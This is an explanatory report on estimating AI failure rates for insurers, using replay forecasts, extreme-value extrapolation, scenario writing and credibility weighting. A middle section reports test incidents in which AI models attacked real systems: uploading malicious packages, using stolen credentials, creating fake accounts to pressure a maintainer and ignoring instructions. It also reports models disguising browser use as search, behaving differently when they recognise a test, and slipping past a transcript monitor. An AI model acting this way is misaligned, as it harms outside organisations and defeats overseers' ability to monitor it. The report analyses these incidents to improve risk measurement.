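The approach also works when a new system replaces an old one. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) notes that researchers have used it where evidence suggests that the new system is an improvement. In the running example, two failures in a million runs justify about 95% confidence that the predecessor's rate is below 6.3 per million. If the analyst is also 90% sure that the new AI model is no worse, the chance that either belief is wrong is at most 15% (5% plus 10%), so the analyst can be at least 85% sure that the new model's rate is below 6.3 per million.

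The remaining 15% of the probability could fall on any higher failure rate, but a very high one would probably have shown up in the 30,000 trials. Given those trials, the highest possible average failure rate is 8.3 per million. If the analyst is only 50% sure that the new AI model is no worse, that figure rises to 17 per million, about the same as the earlier estimate that ignored the predecessor. The old record is therefore useful only if the analyst has good reasons from outside that record to think the new model is no worse.

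### From a thousand prompts to a hundred thousand

A test can measure how likely a failure is, as well as whether one occurred. An AI model's answers vary, so a prompt that produced a harmless answer once may produce a harmful one if the tester repeats it thousands of times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the chance that each prompt in a small test produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. They then estimate the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of prompts.

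The extrapolation relies on the extreme-value distribution described earlier for yearly losses, in the case where ξ approaches zero. If only one prompt in n has an elicitation probability above p, then for large n, −log(−log p) rises linearly with log n. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend it to larger n.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. The values of −log p are 13.8 and 9.2, so the value falls by a third when the set of prompts becomes ten times larger. If that pattern continues, the next two values are 6.1 and 4.1. The worst prompt in 10,000 should therefore produce the behaviour about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7% of the time. A tester who asked each of the original 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have recorded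 no failures.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the riskiest ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

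The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. The forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer that a failure is likely to appear at scale, but not to set an insurance price. The method also assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source, which isn't true when an attacker learns from each refusal.

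Williams and colleagues suggest another way to find rare failures, which is to test risky conversations more often than they occur in real use and then weight the results to correct for this. If a developer tests one risky type 100 times as often as it occurs, each failure found there counts as one-hundredth of a failure. This works only if the developer already knows which conversations are risky.

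### Replaying yesterday's conversations

Friedman's insurance simulations applied past storms to present-day buildings, and OpenAI does something similar with conversations. It takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes the old AI model's last response from each and has the new AI model write a replacement. A separate AI model checks the replacements for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share that misbehave is the forecast failure rate for the new release.

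Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying information removed. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their forecasts before looking at the results from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across several releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. A typical error would be to forecast 15 failures in 100,000 messages when the true number is 10.

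Using the predecessor's rate unchanged was nearly as good as the replay forecast. For GPT-5.4, the replay forecast was better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It was better in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate had changed less. An analyst cannot use this to choose between the two forecasts, because nobody knows before release which rates will change. Averaging them is a reasonable compromise, with more weight on the replay when the developer has made large changes to the model.

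The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the AI model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages and the true rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations, so any difference from real use had to come from the simulation rather than the choice of conversations. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. Without its faults, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

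Those faults are harder to remove when an AI model works with tools, because it may need files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Running an untested model on live systems would be dangerous, so OpenAI has a second model imitate the tools' responses. When the second model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code and past tool responses, a grader could tell the real version from the simulated one about half the time, no better than guessing.

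An insurer or regulator without access to private conversations can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of volunteers' conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. The estimates from public data are accurate enough to check whether a developer's published figure is plausible.

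Replay cannot measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages, or 5 per million, which is higher than the predecessor's rate of 2 per million in the running example. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

### When users ask for something new

Replaying old conversations with a new AI model can underestimate its failure rate, because people give a better model harder work. Replaying past storms against today's buildings avoids this problem, since stronger buildings do not change a storm's course. Suppose a new AI model fails on 1 in 100,000 easy tasks and 1 in 1,000 hard ones. If 1% of the old conversations involved hard tasks, the replay forecasts about 2 failures per 100,000. If 10% of the tasks users give the new model are hard, the true rate will be about 11 per 100,000, more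 than five times the forecast, even though the replay measured both failure rates correctly.

Judging by the factor of 2.5, such shifts were modest between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. But those releases were only months apart and did similar work. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what an AI model can do.

A developer can reduce the problem by publishing a separate failure rate for each type of task. The analyst can then weight these rates by the mix of tasks forecast for the new model, much as hurricane modellers reweight an event set. This method still leaves out any type of task that nobody gave the old model.

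OpenAI's replay also regenerates only one response, so it misses failures that develop over hours of work. In an account of its work on AI models that carry out long tasks, OpenAI says tests should match real tasks in length as well as type. Several failures in 2026 showed the need for this.

### The incidents during cybersecurity tests

Developers test an AI model's hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of data. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its AI models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during such exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident that its first search had missed. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active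 work.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet was simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found similar behaviour in its own exercises that July. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests AI models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters turned off. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the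 UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs.

An analyst could calculate very different failure rates from these events. Nine in 43 is 21%, with a 95% range from about 11% to 35%. Anthropic's wider search covered 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents at that level of severity, a rate of less than 1 in 100 million. The two figures count somewhat different things, but they differ mainly because most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no opportunity to fail in this way. An automatic scan flagged only 9.2 million of them for possible internet access, and few of those involved an AI model under instructions to attack something. A failure rate is meaningful only if its conditions are stated, and the denominator should include only runs in which the failure could have happened.

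Instructions were one of the conditions that affected the failure rate. Anthropic replayed part of the incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. In the unmodified replay, the model interacted with the company's system 69% of the time. The rate was 67% with added evidence that the company was real, 23% with a notice on the system that access was not permitted, and zero with a direct instruction from the operator. An insurer could therefore reasonably charge less to a firm that states clearly which systems its AI model may touch.

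But instructions did not always work with Mythos 5. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed AISI's incident in a simulation after editing the AI model's summary of its earlier work. When they added 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, Mythos 5 attacked in every run, although it usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An AI model's answers about what it would do are therefore poor evidence of its failure rate.

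Anthropic's checks before release also gave no warning, because they had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Thousands of runs without a failure on other exercises would have produced a low upper bound on the failure rate, but only for the conditions in those exercises.

One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the AI model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. A failure rate estimated from the monitor's count would have been far too low for Mythos 5 but roughly right for other AI models.

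### Failure rates and capability

AISI then built 100 simulated exercises to measure how common the behaviour was. Anthropic built its own version and counted a wider range of harmful actions, such as creating a false identity. Both tested these four Claude models, listed oldest first.

| AI model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic: took at least one severely harmful action |
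|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

The rate rose sharply with Mythos 5 and then fell, although Mythos 5.1 was at least as capable. By contrast, the rate for OpenAI's models in AISI's test rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Capability may be a reasonable basis for estimating misuse, but these results don't support using it alone to predict failures.

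They also show that a predecessor's record can be a poor guide to a new model. An analyst who expected Mythos 5 to fail at the same rate as Opus 4.8 would have been wrong by a factor of more than seven. If changes of that size are typical for this kind of failure, the limit calculated earlier drops from about two failures to a quarter of a failure, and the analyst should rely almost entirely on tests of the new model.

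The rates in the two tests differ too much to use directly. Mythos 5.1's rate is about 100 times higher in Anthropic's test, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action and partly because its automated tester tried to provoke them. Mythos 5 was by far the worst of the four models in both tests, so the ranking is better evidence than the rates.

Replaying a single incident is even less reliable. When Anthropic had Opus 5 take over from Mythos 5 just before a harmful step, Opus 5 always declined to continue. When it took over from an unreleased research model in another incident, it almost always continued. An analyst with only one of these transcripts would have concluded that Opus 5 was safe or that it was dangerous, depending on which transcript they had.

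### Reading a measured fall

The newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's test, but they also wrote more often in their reasoning that someone might be testing their behaviour. Mythos 5 mentioned this in only 2% of runs. An AI model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave worse in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better behaviour.

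If an AI model never attacks when it recognises a test, its measured attack rate is the rate in unrecognised runs multiplied by the share of runs that go unrecognised. For recognition alone to explain the drop from Mythos 5's 60% to Opus 5's 1%, Opus 5 would have to recognise the test in more than 98% of runs. If it recognised the test in 80% of runs, its attack rate in the rest would be 5%, still far below 60%. Some real improvement therefore seems likely, but its size is uncertain because AI models may recognise a test without writing it down, and may do so most often in the scenarios where they would otherwise attack.

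The measured rate can also be too high, because an AI model that correctly concludes that its surroundings are simulated may attack because nobody can be hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's runs that its tools' responses were fabricated, so its measured rate of 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. In Anthropic's version of the test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. This is only partly reassuring, because Mythos 5 also stated that its environment was simulated while it was attacking real systems.

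Replayed conversations largely avoid the problem for ordinary chat. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with about 99% or more of traditional tests. Nobody has shown that this holds for day-long tasks in which an AI model can inspect its surroundings.

Anthropic checked Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity, as well as its writing, for signs that the AI model recognised it was being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this recognition appeared to influence a choice in 43% of the transcripts from its behaviour tests, up from 32–36% for three earlier AI models. Anthropic did not report whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. The true failure rate would be 43 percentage points higher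 than the measured one if recognition prevented a failure in every one of those transcripts, and the measured rate would need no correction if it prevented none. Developers could narrow that range by repeating the same tasks with the signs of a test removed and publishing both failure rates.

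## Adding events that have never happened

A developer can test an AI model only for failures that someone has thought of, and event sets have the same limit. Reweighting changes the rates of events already in the table, and resampling copies or removes them, so a missing event keeps a rate of zero under either method. To add one, a modeller needs a description of the event, its loss and its yearly rate. Several methods supply the description and the loss, but the rate is much harder to estimate.

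### Terrorism after September 2001

Insurers faced this problem suddenly in 2001. According to RMS's *Terrorism Risk in the Post-9/11 Era* (2011), American commercial policies had typically neither excluded terrorism nor charged for it. The costliest earlier attack, a bomb near London's NatWest Tower, had cost insurers about $1 billion. *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models* (Mitchell and Silke, 2023) puts the property and business losses from the attacks of 11 September at about $21 billion.

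RMS launched a terrorism risk model a year later. Insurance Journal reported that RMS built it using expert elicitation, to collect the judgements of senior US officials, and game theory, the mathematics of opponents who anticipate each other's choices. The model's architect, the mathematician Gordon Woo, said that the usual approach to natural catastrophes was "simply not up to the challenge", according to the magazine CFO.

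The events come from a list of possible targets. RMS's list has about 7,000 targets, and the lists in two competing products, Touchstone and Sunstone, have about 300,000 and 1.3 million. The program pairs each target with suitable types of attack, calculates the damage to insured property nearby and multiplies the loss by a rate. Calculating the damage is an engineering problem much like estimating wind or earthquake damage.

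A long list can still have gaps. Mitchell and Silke point out that only Sunstone includes shootings and trucks driven into crowds, which have been common in the West in recent years. The other two concentrate on attacks that could destroy a lot of property. (Mitchell's contact address is at Guy Carpenter, which owns Sunstone, but the article also calls Sunstone's approach to probabilities simplistic and somewhat arbitrary.)

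### The path of least resistance

Unlike an earthquake, a terrorist may seek out the weakest building. Woo argues in *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment* that attackers follow the path of least resistance and switch targets when security improves. RMS's *Fifteen Years After 7/7* (2020) gives the London bombings of July 2005 as an example. The bombers attacked public transport, which had minimal security, rather than a well-defended government building.

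To turn this into numbers, experts rank targets by how attractive they are to attackers, considering their symbolic value and the harm an attack would cause. Woo assumes that attractiveness, U, falls by a constant factor from one rank to the next. Attackers then spread their choices so that defenders gain nothing by moving guards from one target to another. Under Woo's assumptions, the chance that they choose a given target is proportional to

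U^(λ − 1)

Here λ describes how quickly extra security stops helping at the most attractive targets. Suppose four targets have attractiveness 8, 4, 2 and 1. If attackers chose in proportion to attractiveness, the first target would have a 53% chance of being attacked and the last 7%. With λ at 1.5, the chances are 39% and 14%, which moves some of the risk to softer targets. With λ at 2.5, the first target's chance rises to 66%. The formula therefore produces Woo's shift to softer targets only if λ is below 2, and the modeller has to justify the chosen value of λ with data or expert judgement.

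This calculation shows where an attack is likely to happen if there is one, but not how often attacks happen. For the United States, RMS assumed in 2011 that terrorists plan four large attacks a year on average and that 80–90% of them fail. That implies four to eight successful attacks in a decade, but there had been none in the decade since September 2001. If attacks were independent, these rates would give at most a 2% chance of a decade with none.

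RMS replied that the figure of four was deliberately conservative and that it does not treat attacks as independent, because governments tighten security after each success. Woo illustrates the effect of tighter security with a formula. If attacks succeed at a rate of U a year while security is relaxed (a different U from the one above), and tightened security relaxes at a rate of V a year, the long-run rate of successful attacks is UV / (U + V). With one success a year under relaxed security and four years of tight security after each, the long-run rate is one success every five years.

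RMS counted nearly 40 attempted attacks in the United States over the decade, which still suggests that its assumed success rate of 10–20% was too high. If all 40 failed and their outcomes were independent, the analyst can be 95% confident that no more than about 7% of such attempts succeed. RMS's *Managing the Changing Landscape of Terrorism Risk* (2014) later lowered the modelled frequency of large attacks for Canada and four European countries.

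Mitchell and Silke criticise all three products for deriving frequencies from incident databases and expert opinion. The databases mostly record attacks that at least partly succeeded, and nobody without access to intelligence knows how many plots the authorities stopped. RMS partly avoids this problem by counting plots that reached court, but court records omit plots that nobody discovered. *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (Willis, Morral and colleagues, 2005), a report from the research organisation RAND, advised the US government to use population weighted by density as a simple indicator of risk until reliable event-based models existed.

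Woo (2005) acknowledged the problem too, describing the field as "nascent" and the numbers as ambiguous in *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA*, a paper submitted to Congress. Woo (2004) explains in *Managing the Risk of Terrorism* that RMS lets clients recalculate their losses under alternative "Risk Outlooks". This shows clients how much a decision depends on the rates, though it doesn't make any of the rates more accurate.

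### How a near miss could have been worse

In 2017 Woo and Lloyd's, the London insurance market, described another source of events, which they called downward counterfactuals. The analyst takes a real event and asks how it could have turned out worse. People more often ask how a disaster could have been avoided, so they tend to forget near misses that did little harm.

Changing one fact about a past event can make the loss larger but the event less probable. In 2010, a car bomb in New York's Times Square failed to ignite. RMS says that it might have worked if the bomber, Faisal Shahzad, had recruited an expert bomb maker, but that every extra accomplice would have made discovery more likely.

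Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum describe a near miss involving AI in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report from CyberCube, which sells cyber risk models to insurers. According to the report, Claude Fable 5 was available for only three days in June 2026 before it was withdrawn, and it returned on 1 July after several weeks of negotiations with the US government. CyberCube calls this the first time the government had directly forced the shutdown of a consumer AI model. Few businesses could have come to depend on the model in three days, so the disruption was probably small.

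Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above and makes the event worse. All the figures are invented. Each firm that depends on the AI model and has no replacement loses $20,000 a day.

| Change | Firms affected | Days without a replacement | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: withdrawal after three days | 100 | 1 | $2m |
| Withdrawal comes a year after release | 10,000 | 1 | $200m |
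| The order also covers the developer's older AI models | 10,000 | 5 | $1bn |
| Rival services cannot cope with the sudden demand | 10,000 | 20 | $4bn |

The exercise produces an event that was missing from the record and a rough estimate of its loss. It also shows that an insurer should ask its customers how long they would need to switch to another AI model. Customers can measure this time by practising the switch.

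The rate remains almost unknown. If an analyst counts one forced shutdown in four years, the 95% range for the yearly rate runs from about 0.006 to 1.4. The analyst must then multiply this rate by the chance of all three changes, which the original event doesn't help to estimate. If each change had a 25% chance, one shutdown in 64 would reach the last row, and if each had a 50% chance, one in eight would.

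### Writing scenarios and pricing them

Counterfactuals stay close to events that have happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) aims to cover events that nobody has yet imagined. One team writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters (the people who decide what an insurer covers and at what price) estimates how often such an event would happen and how large the loss would be. The organisers add the result to a running total, publish it and start on another story.

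The idea comes from an exercise that the US Treasury sets for insurers. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with the wind blowing towards the north-east. With these details, an insurer can work out which of its policies would pay. But the Treasury asks only for the loss, so the exercise supports the first half of the proposal much better than the second, in which underwriters also supply a rate.

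The details that help underwriters estimate the loss make the rate harder to estimate. A bomb on that corner at that hour has a rate of practically zero, so the underwriters have to estimate a rate for the whole group of events the story represents, such as any radioactive bomb in the centre of a large city. If two stories represent overlapping groups, adding their rates counts some events twice.

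Keeping the writers and underwriters apart is sensible, because a vivid story can make an event seem likely, and underwriters who did not write it may find it easier to assign a low rate. Carpenter and colleagues also argue mathematically that speculation improves the estimate. If an analyst who does not speculate would notice an imaginable event with probability π, that analyst underestimates the average annual loss by

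(1 − π) × rate × loss

A $1 billion event with an annual rate of 0.01 contributes $10 million a year to the true expected loss. With π at 20%, the analyst misses $8 million of it.

This result assumes that the underwriters' figures are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues concede that imagined losses can't be checked against reality, and they allow for random errors in the losses. A rate that is consistently too high would distort the estimate more. If the underwriters set the rate at 0.2 instead of 0.01, they would add $200 million a year to the estimated average loss, which is $190 million too much. The paper discusses such overanxious estimates and relies on sceptical underwriters to prevent them. Its claim that even biased speculation is better than none is therefore convincing for finding events but not for estimating average losses.

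Scenario writers have biases and may choose dramatic events or events similar to ones they already know. Carpenter and colleagues recommend varied teams. They also suggest keeping some scenarios private, because an AI system with harmful aims could avoid the actions that people have already imagined and are prepared to detect. They acknowledge that their formula treats catastrophes as independent, although one newly discovered weakness could lead to a series of attacks.

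### Borrowing losses from something similar

When an event has no loss data, an analyst can borrow a distribution from a process that resembles it. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) illustrates this with an invented business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Picking by hand takes 10 units of time on average. For AI-controlled robots, Perrier assumes an average of 8 units when all goes well, plus a 2% chance of an extreme delay.

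In one simulation, using AI at all three stages cut the average total from 13.0 to 11.8 but raised the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63. In a second simulation, which moved the business between working and failed states, AI also made the worst outcomes more severe, but it raised the overall average from 39.6 to 43.9. Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers the average and makes extreme losses worse. Only the increase in extreme losses appears in both simulations, and it follows largely from the assumption that AI adds rare, extreme failures.

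The result depends heavily on the 2% figure. Suppose picking an order by hand costs $10 on average, while a robot costs $8 when it works and $1,000 when it fails badly. With a 2% chance of failure, the robot costs about $28 an order on average, nearly three times as much as picking by hand. With a 0.1% chance, it costs about $9 and is cheaper. The ordinary costs came from the similar process, but someone had to guess how often the extreme ones occur.

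Perrier recommends replacing the borrowed figures as real data arrive. This is quick for a warehouse, because 150 orders without an extreme failure would be strong evidence that the chance of one is below 2%. For a catastrophe that might happen once in decades, the borrowed guess could remain for as long as the calculation is used.

### A vendor's list of AI events

CyberCube's report sorts AI losses into six "event families". It gives no rates and no modelled losses.

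| Event family | What goes wrong | One of CyberCube's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The way developers build an AI model, or what it produces, breaks the law | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books |
| Output generation failure | A person acts on wrong information from an AI model | Deloitte's partial refund for an Australian government report with invented citations |
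| Automated decision failure | An AI model takes a harmful action itself | An OpenAI model's break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face during a test |
| AI physical perils | A bad decision injures people or damages property | A $243 million verdict against Tesla after a fatal crash |
| Adversarial exploitation | Criminals use AI or manipulate it | A theft of about $25.6 million from the engineering firm Arup, using faked colleagues on a video call |
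| Supply chain and dependency failure | An AI service fails or becomes unavailable | The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 |

The list is useful for checking whether an event set has left out a whole type of loss, and whether an insurer's ordinary policies might have to pay for it. CyberCube has a commercial interest in persuading insurers that AI needs a new framework, but its examples are good evidence that AI losses reach far beyond cyber insurance. But since those examples have all happened, the families mainly organise known kinds of harm. They also overlap, so an analyst who assigned a rate to each family could count the same incidents twice. For example, if an employee puts company secrets into a public AI service, the incident belongs in the first family if it was a mistake and in the fifth if it was malicious.

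### When one fault reaches every firm

The sixth family includes the events most likely to be missing from a record of individual claims. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. It should expect 100 losses a year, costing $100 million. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than 150 in a year is about one in a million. But suppose all the firms use the same AI model, and the only cause of loss is a fault in that model that has a 1% chance of appearing in a year and would affect every firm. The expected number of losses is still 100, but each year there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 10,000, costing $10 billion.

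A mixture of the two is more realistic and harder to notice. Suppose each firm has a 0.9% chance each year of a loss from its own causes, and a shared fault that hits all of them has a 0.1% chance each year. The average yearly loss is still about $100 million, and ten years of claims have a 99% chance of containing no shared fault. The 200-year loss is about $116 million, lower than the $126 million for fully independent losses, because the shared fault's $10 billion loss has a return period of 1,000 years and is too rare to be included. An insurer that looked only at the average and the 200-year loss would think its position had improved.

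Perrier connects the stages of the delivery business with a Gaussian copula, a formula that makes separate quantities tend to rise and fall together. Under this formula, the link between two stages fades as their losses become more extreme, unless they are perfectly correlated. The formula therefore suits moderate delays better than a fault that stops every stage at once. Such a fault is simpler to add to the table as a single row.

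After 2001, terrorism insurers looked for concentrations of this kind by drawing circles on a map, often with a radius of 250 or 400 metres, and adding up everything they insured inside each one. An AI insurer can similarly add up the policy limits of all the customers who depend on each AI provider, without estimating how often failures happen. If 6,000 of its 10,000 customers depend on one AI model and each policy pays up to $1 million, a single failure could cost the insurer up to $6 billion. If 2,000 of those customers could switch to another AI model before suffering a loss, the maximum falls to $4 billion.

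The estimate depends on where the insurer draws the boundary. Mitchell and Silke show that RMS's circles can miss the most valuable cluster of buildings because they lie on a fixed grid and don't overlap. Grouping customers by the AI company they pay could cause a similar error, because firms also use the same AI model through cloud services and other companies' software. Laux and colleagues warn that an outside scan may show that a company uses Claude but not for what purpose, so insurers will have to ask, and the answers will go out of date quickly.

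Policy limits cap what an insurer pays, but nothing similar caps the harm to society as a whole, which could exceed the largest scenario anyone has imagined. Invented events are therefore more useful for showing that a loss of a certain size is possible than for ruling out a larger one.

If a catastrophe has not happened in four years of records, the 95% upper limit on its rate is still about 0.75 a year, which is far too high to be useful. An analyst can instead calculate how often the event would have to happen to change a decision. Suppose an insurer expects $100 million a year of other losses. A failure that affected many customers at once and cost $4 billion would raise the insurer's expected annual losses by 10% if it happened once in 400 years on average, and double them if it happened once in 40. Experts then have to judge only whether the rate is above or below those levels, which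 is easier than estimating the rate itself. If they cannot agree on that, the insurer can limit how many of its customers depend on the same AI model, which reduces the possible loss whatever the rate is.

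## Combining the estimates and deciding when they expire

An analyst who needs an estimate for next year has to combine the corrections for exposure, capability and safeguards, each of which adds uncertainty.

### One estimate from start to finish

Suppose an insurer covers a group of firms that let AI models manage customer accounts. With the last generation of models, these firms had 40 incidents a year. The insurer wants to know how many to expect in the first year of a new generation.

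The firms plan to give the new AI model twice as many tasks, which would mean 80 incidents if nothing else changed. The capability factor covers changes in incidents per task before safeguards. It is 1 if the new AI model fails as often as the old one, and could be as high as 4 if people trust it with harder tasks that can go wrong in more ways. The safeguards factor is 0.3 if new checks stop 70% of incidents and 1 if they stop none.

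Expected incidents = 40 × 2 × capability factor × safeguards factor

| | Capability factor | Safeguards factor | Incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 | 0.3 | 24 |
| Central | 2 | 0.55 | 88 |
| Highest | 4 | 1 | 320 |

Changing one factor at a time shows how much each widens the range. With safeguards held at 0.55, the result ranges from 44 to 176 as capability varies. With capability held at 2, it ranges from 48 to 160 as safeguards vary. Capability therefore matters slightly more, and both matter more than chance variation in the old record. A count of 40 is consistent with a true rate of about 29 to 54 a year, so collecting more claims from the old generation would hardly narrow the estimate. The doubling of tasks is also a forecast, and if tasks triple instead, every figure in the table rises by half.

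Reporting only the central figure of 88 would mislead the insurer. Suppose each factor follows a lognormal distribution and has a 90% chance of lying within its range. If the factors are independent, the 90% range for incidents is about 35 to 220, because both factors are unlikely to be near their worst values at once. But a more capable AI model may also be better at getting around safeguards. If the two factors always moved together, the 90% range would be 24 to 320.

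Even if the factors are independent, the average is about 103, because the high outcomes lie further from the centre than the low ones. An insurer that charged for 88 incidents would lose money on average, and one that charged for 110 would still have about a one-in-three chance of charging too little.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for turning such an estimate into a premium. The formula multiplies the probability of an incident by its cost and by the amount of AI use, adjusts for the type of system and the business sector, and divides by one minus the profit margin. At $50,000 an incident, 103 incidents cost $5.15 million, and a 10% margin raises the premium to about $5.7 million.

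Their formula also multiplies the premium by a loading for failures that hit many customers at once. Adding a separate amount would be better, because the cost of a shared failure depends on how many customers use the same AI model, not on how many ordinary incidents they have.

### Weighting the record against outside evidence

Actuaries rarely rely on an insurer's own claims alone. They combine them with an outside estimate, such as an industry average, using a method called credibility weighting:

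Estimate = Z × own data + (1 − Z) × outside estimate

Z is between 0 and 1. A simple rule sets it to n / (n + c), where n is the number of incidents in the insurer's own record and c is the number of incidents the outside estimate is worth as evidence. An outside estimate with a 90% range of 35 to 220 is worth about three incidents.

While the old generation is in use, n is 40. If the outside estimate is worth three incidents, Z is 40/43, or 0.93, and the outside estimate gets only 7% of the weight. When the new generation arrives, the insurer's own estimate becomes the adjusted figure of 103. Because the two factors are uncertain, the 40 old incidents now count as only about three, by the same calculation that discounts a predecessor's test record. Z falls to 3/6, or 0.5. Leaving it at 0.93 would treat the old incidents as strong evidence about the new AI model, even though that model caused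 none of them.

For a rough outside estimate, the insurer could use two indices that Trout and colleagues built from public data. From 2023 to 2025, their index of AI incidents grew by about 100% a year and their index of AI use by about 350%, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 56% a year. Applying this decline to the 80 incidents expected after the doubling of tasks gives about 36. Averaging 36 with 103 gives about 70.

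The insurer should be cautious about this reduction. Trout and colleagues warn that their data are noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. The indices also combine many kinds of incident and use, and these may have little to do with managing customer accounts. If the insurer gives the outside estimate the weight of only one incident, Z is 0.75 and the combined estimate is 86.

Evidence from the new AI model can soon outweigh the earlier evidence. Suppose the model causes 15 incidents in its first month, a rate of 180 a year. The earlier evidence is worth six incidents in total, so Z for the new data is 15/21, or 0.71, and the estimate rises from 70 to about 149. But for an event that happens once a century, Z would take about 300 years to reach one half against an outside estimate worth three incidents.

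### When an estimate expires

Insurers usually sell one-year policies, but AI developers do not release new models on that schedule. Suppose a group of customers has 10 incidents a month for four months, and then a new AI model raises the rate to 25 a month for the other eight. The year's total is 240 incidents, twice the 120 expected at the original rate. Trout and colleagues say that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, a one-year estimate has to cover an eightfold increase in task length.

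Shorter policies reduce the cost of being wrong. If the insurer sells one-year policies evenly through the year, the policies in force on the release date keep the old price until they expire, the last of them a year later. On average, half of the customers are still paying the old price during that year, so the insurer pays for 15 extra incidents a month × 12 months × ½, or 90 incidents that its prices did not account for. With three-month policies, the figure is about 23. But shorter policies shift some of the risk to customers, who may face a much higher price or find no cover just after the danger has increased.

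An analyst can also make an estimate expire when something relevant happens, with a fixed date as a backstop.

| What ends the estimate | What to do next |
|---|---|
| A developer releases a clearly more capable AI model that customers or attackers can use | Re-estimate capability and exposure, and lower Z for the old record |
| A developer or customer changes the safeguards, or different people gain access | Re-estimate the safeguards factor and, for misuse, the number of attackers |
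| Minor incidents go above or below limits set in advance | Check reporting and exposure, then re-estimate the rate |
| Six months pass | Check everything, in case nobody noticed an earlier change |

The limits for minor incidents need care because the analyst checks them every month. If the expected number is 10 a month, chance alone produces 16 or more in about 5% of months. An analyst who re-estimated whenever the count reached 16 would have a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Raising the limit to 19 reduces that to about 8%, and if the expected number jumped to 25, the count would still have a 91% chance of reaching the limit in the first month. If incidents arrive in batches with a common cause, the limit has to be higher. A month with two incidents or fewer should also prompt a check, since it may mean people have stopped reporting them.

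### How Florida certifies hurricane models

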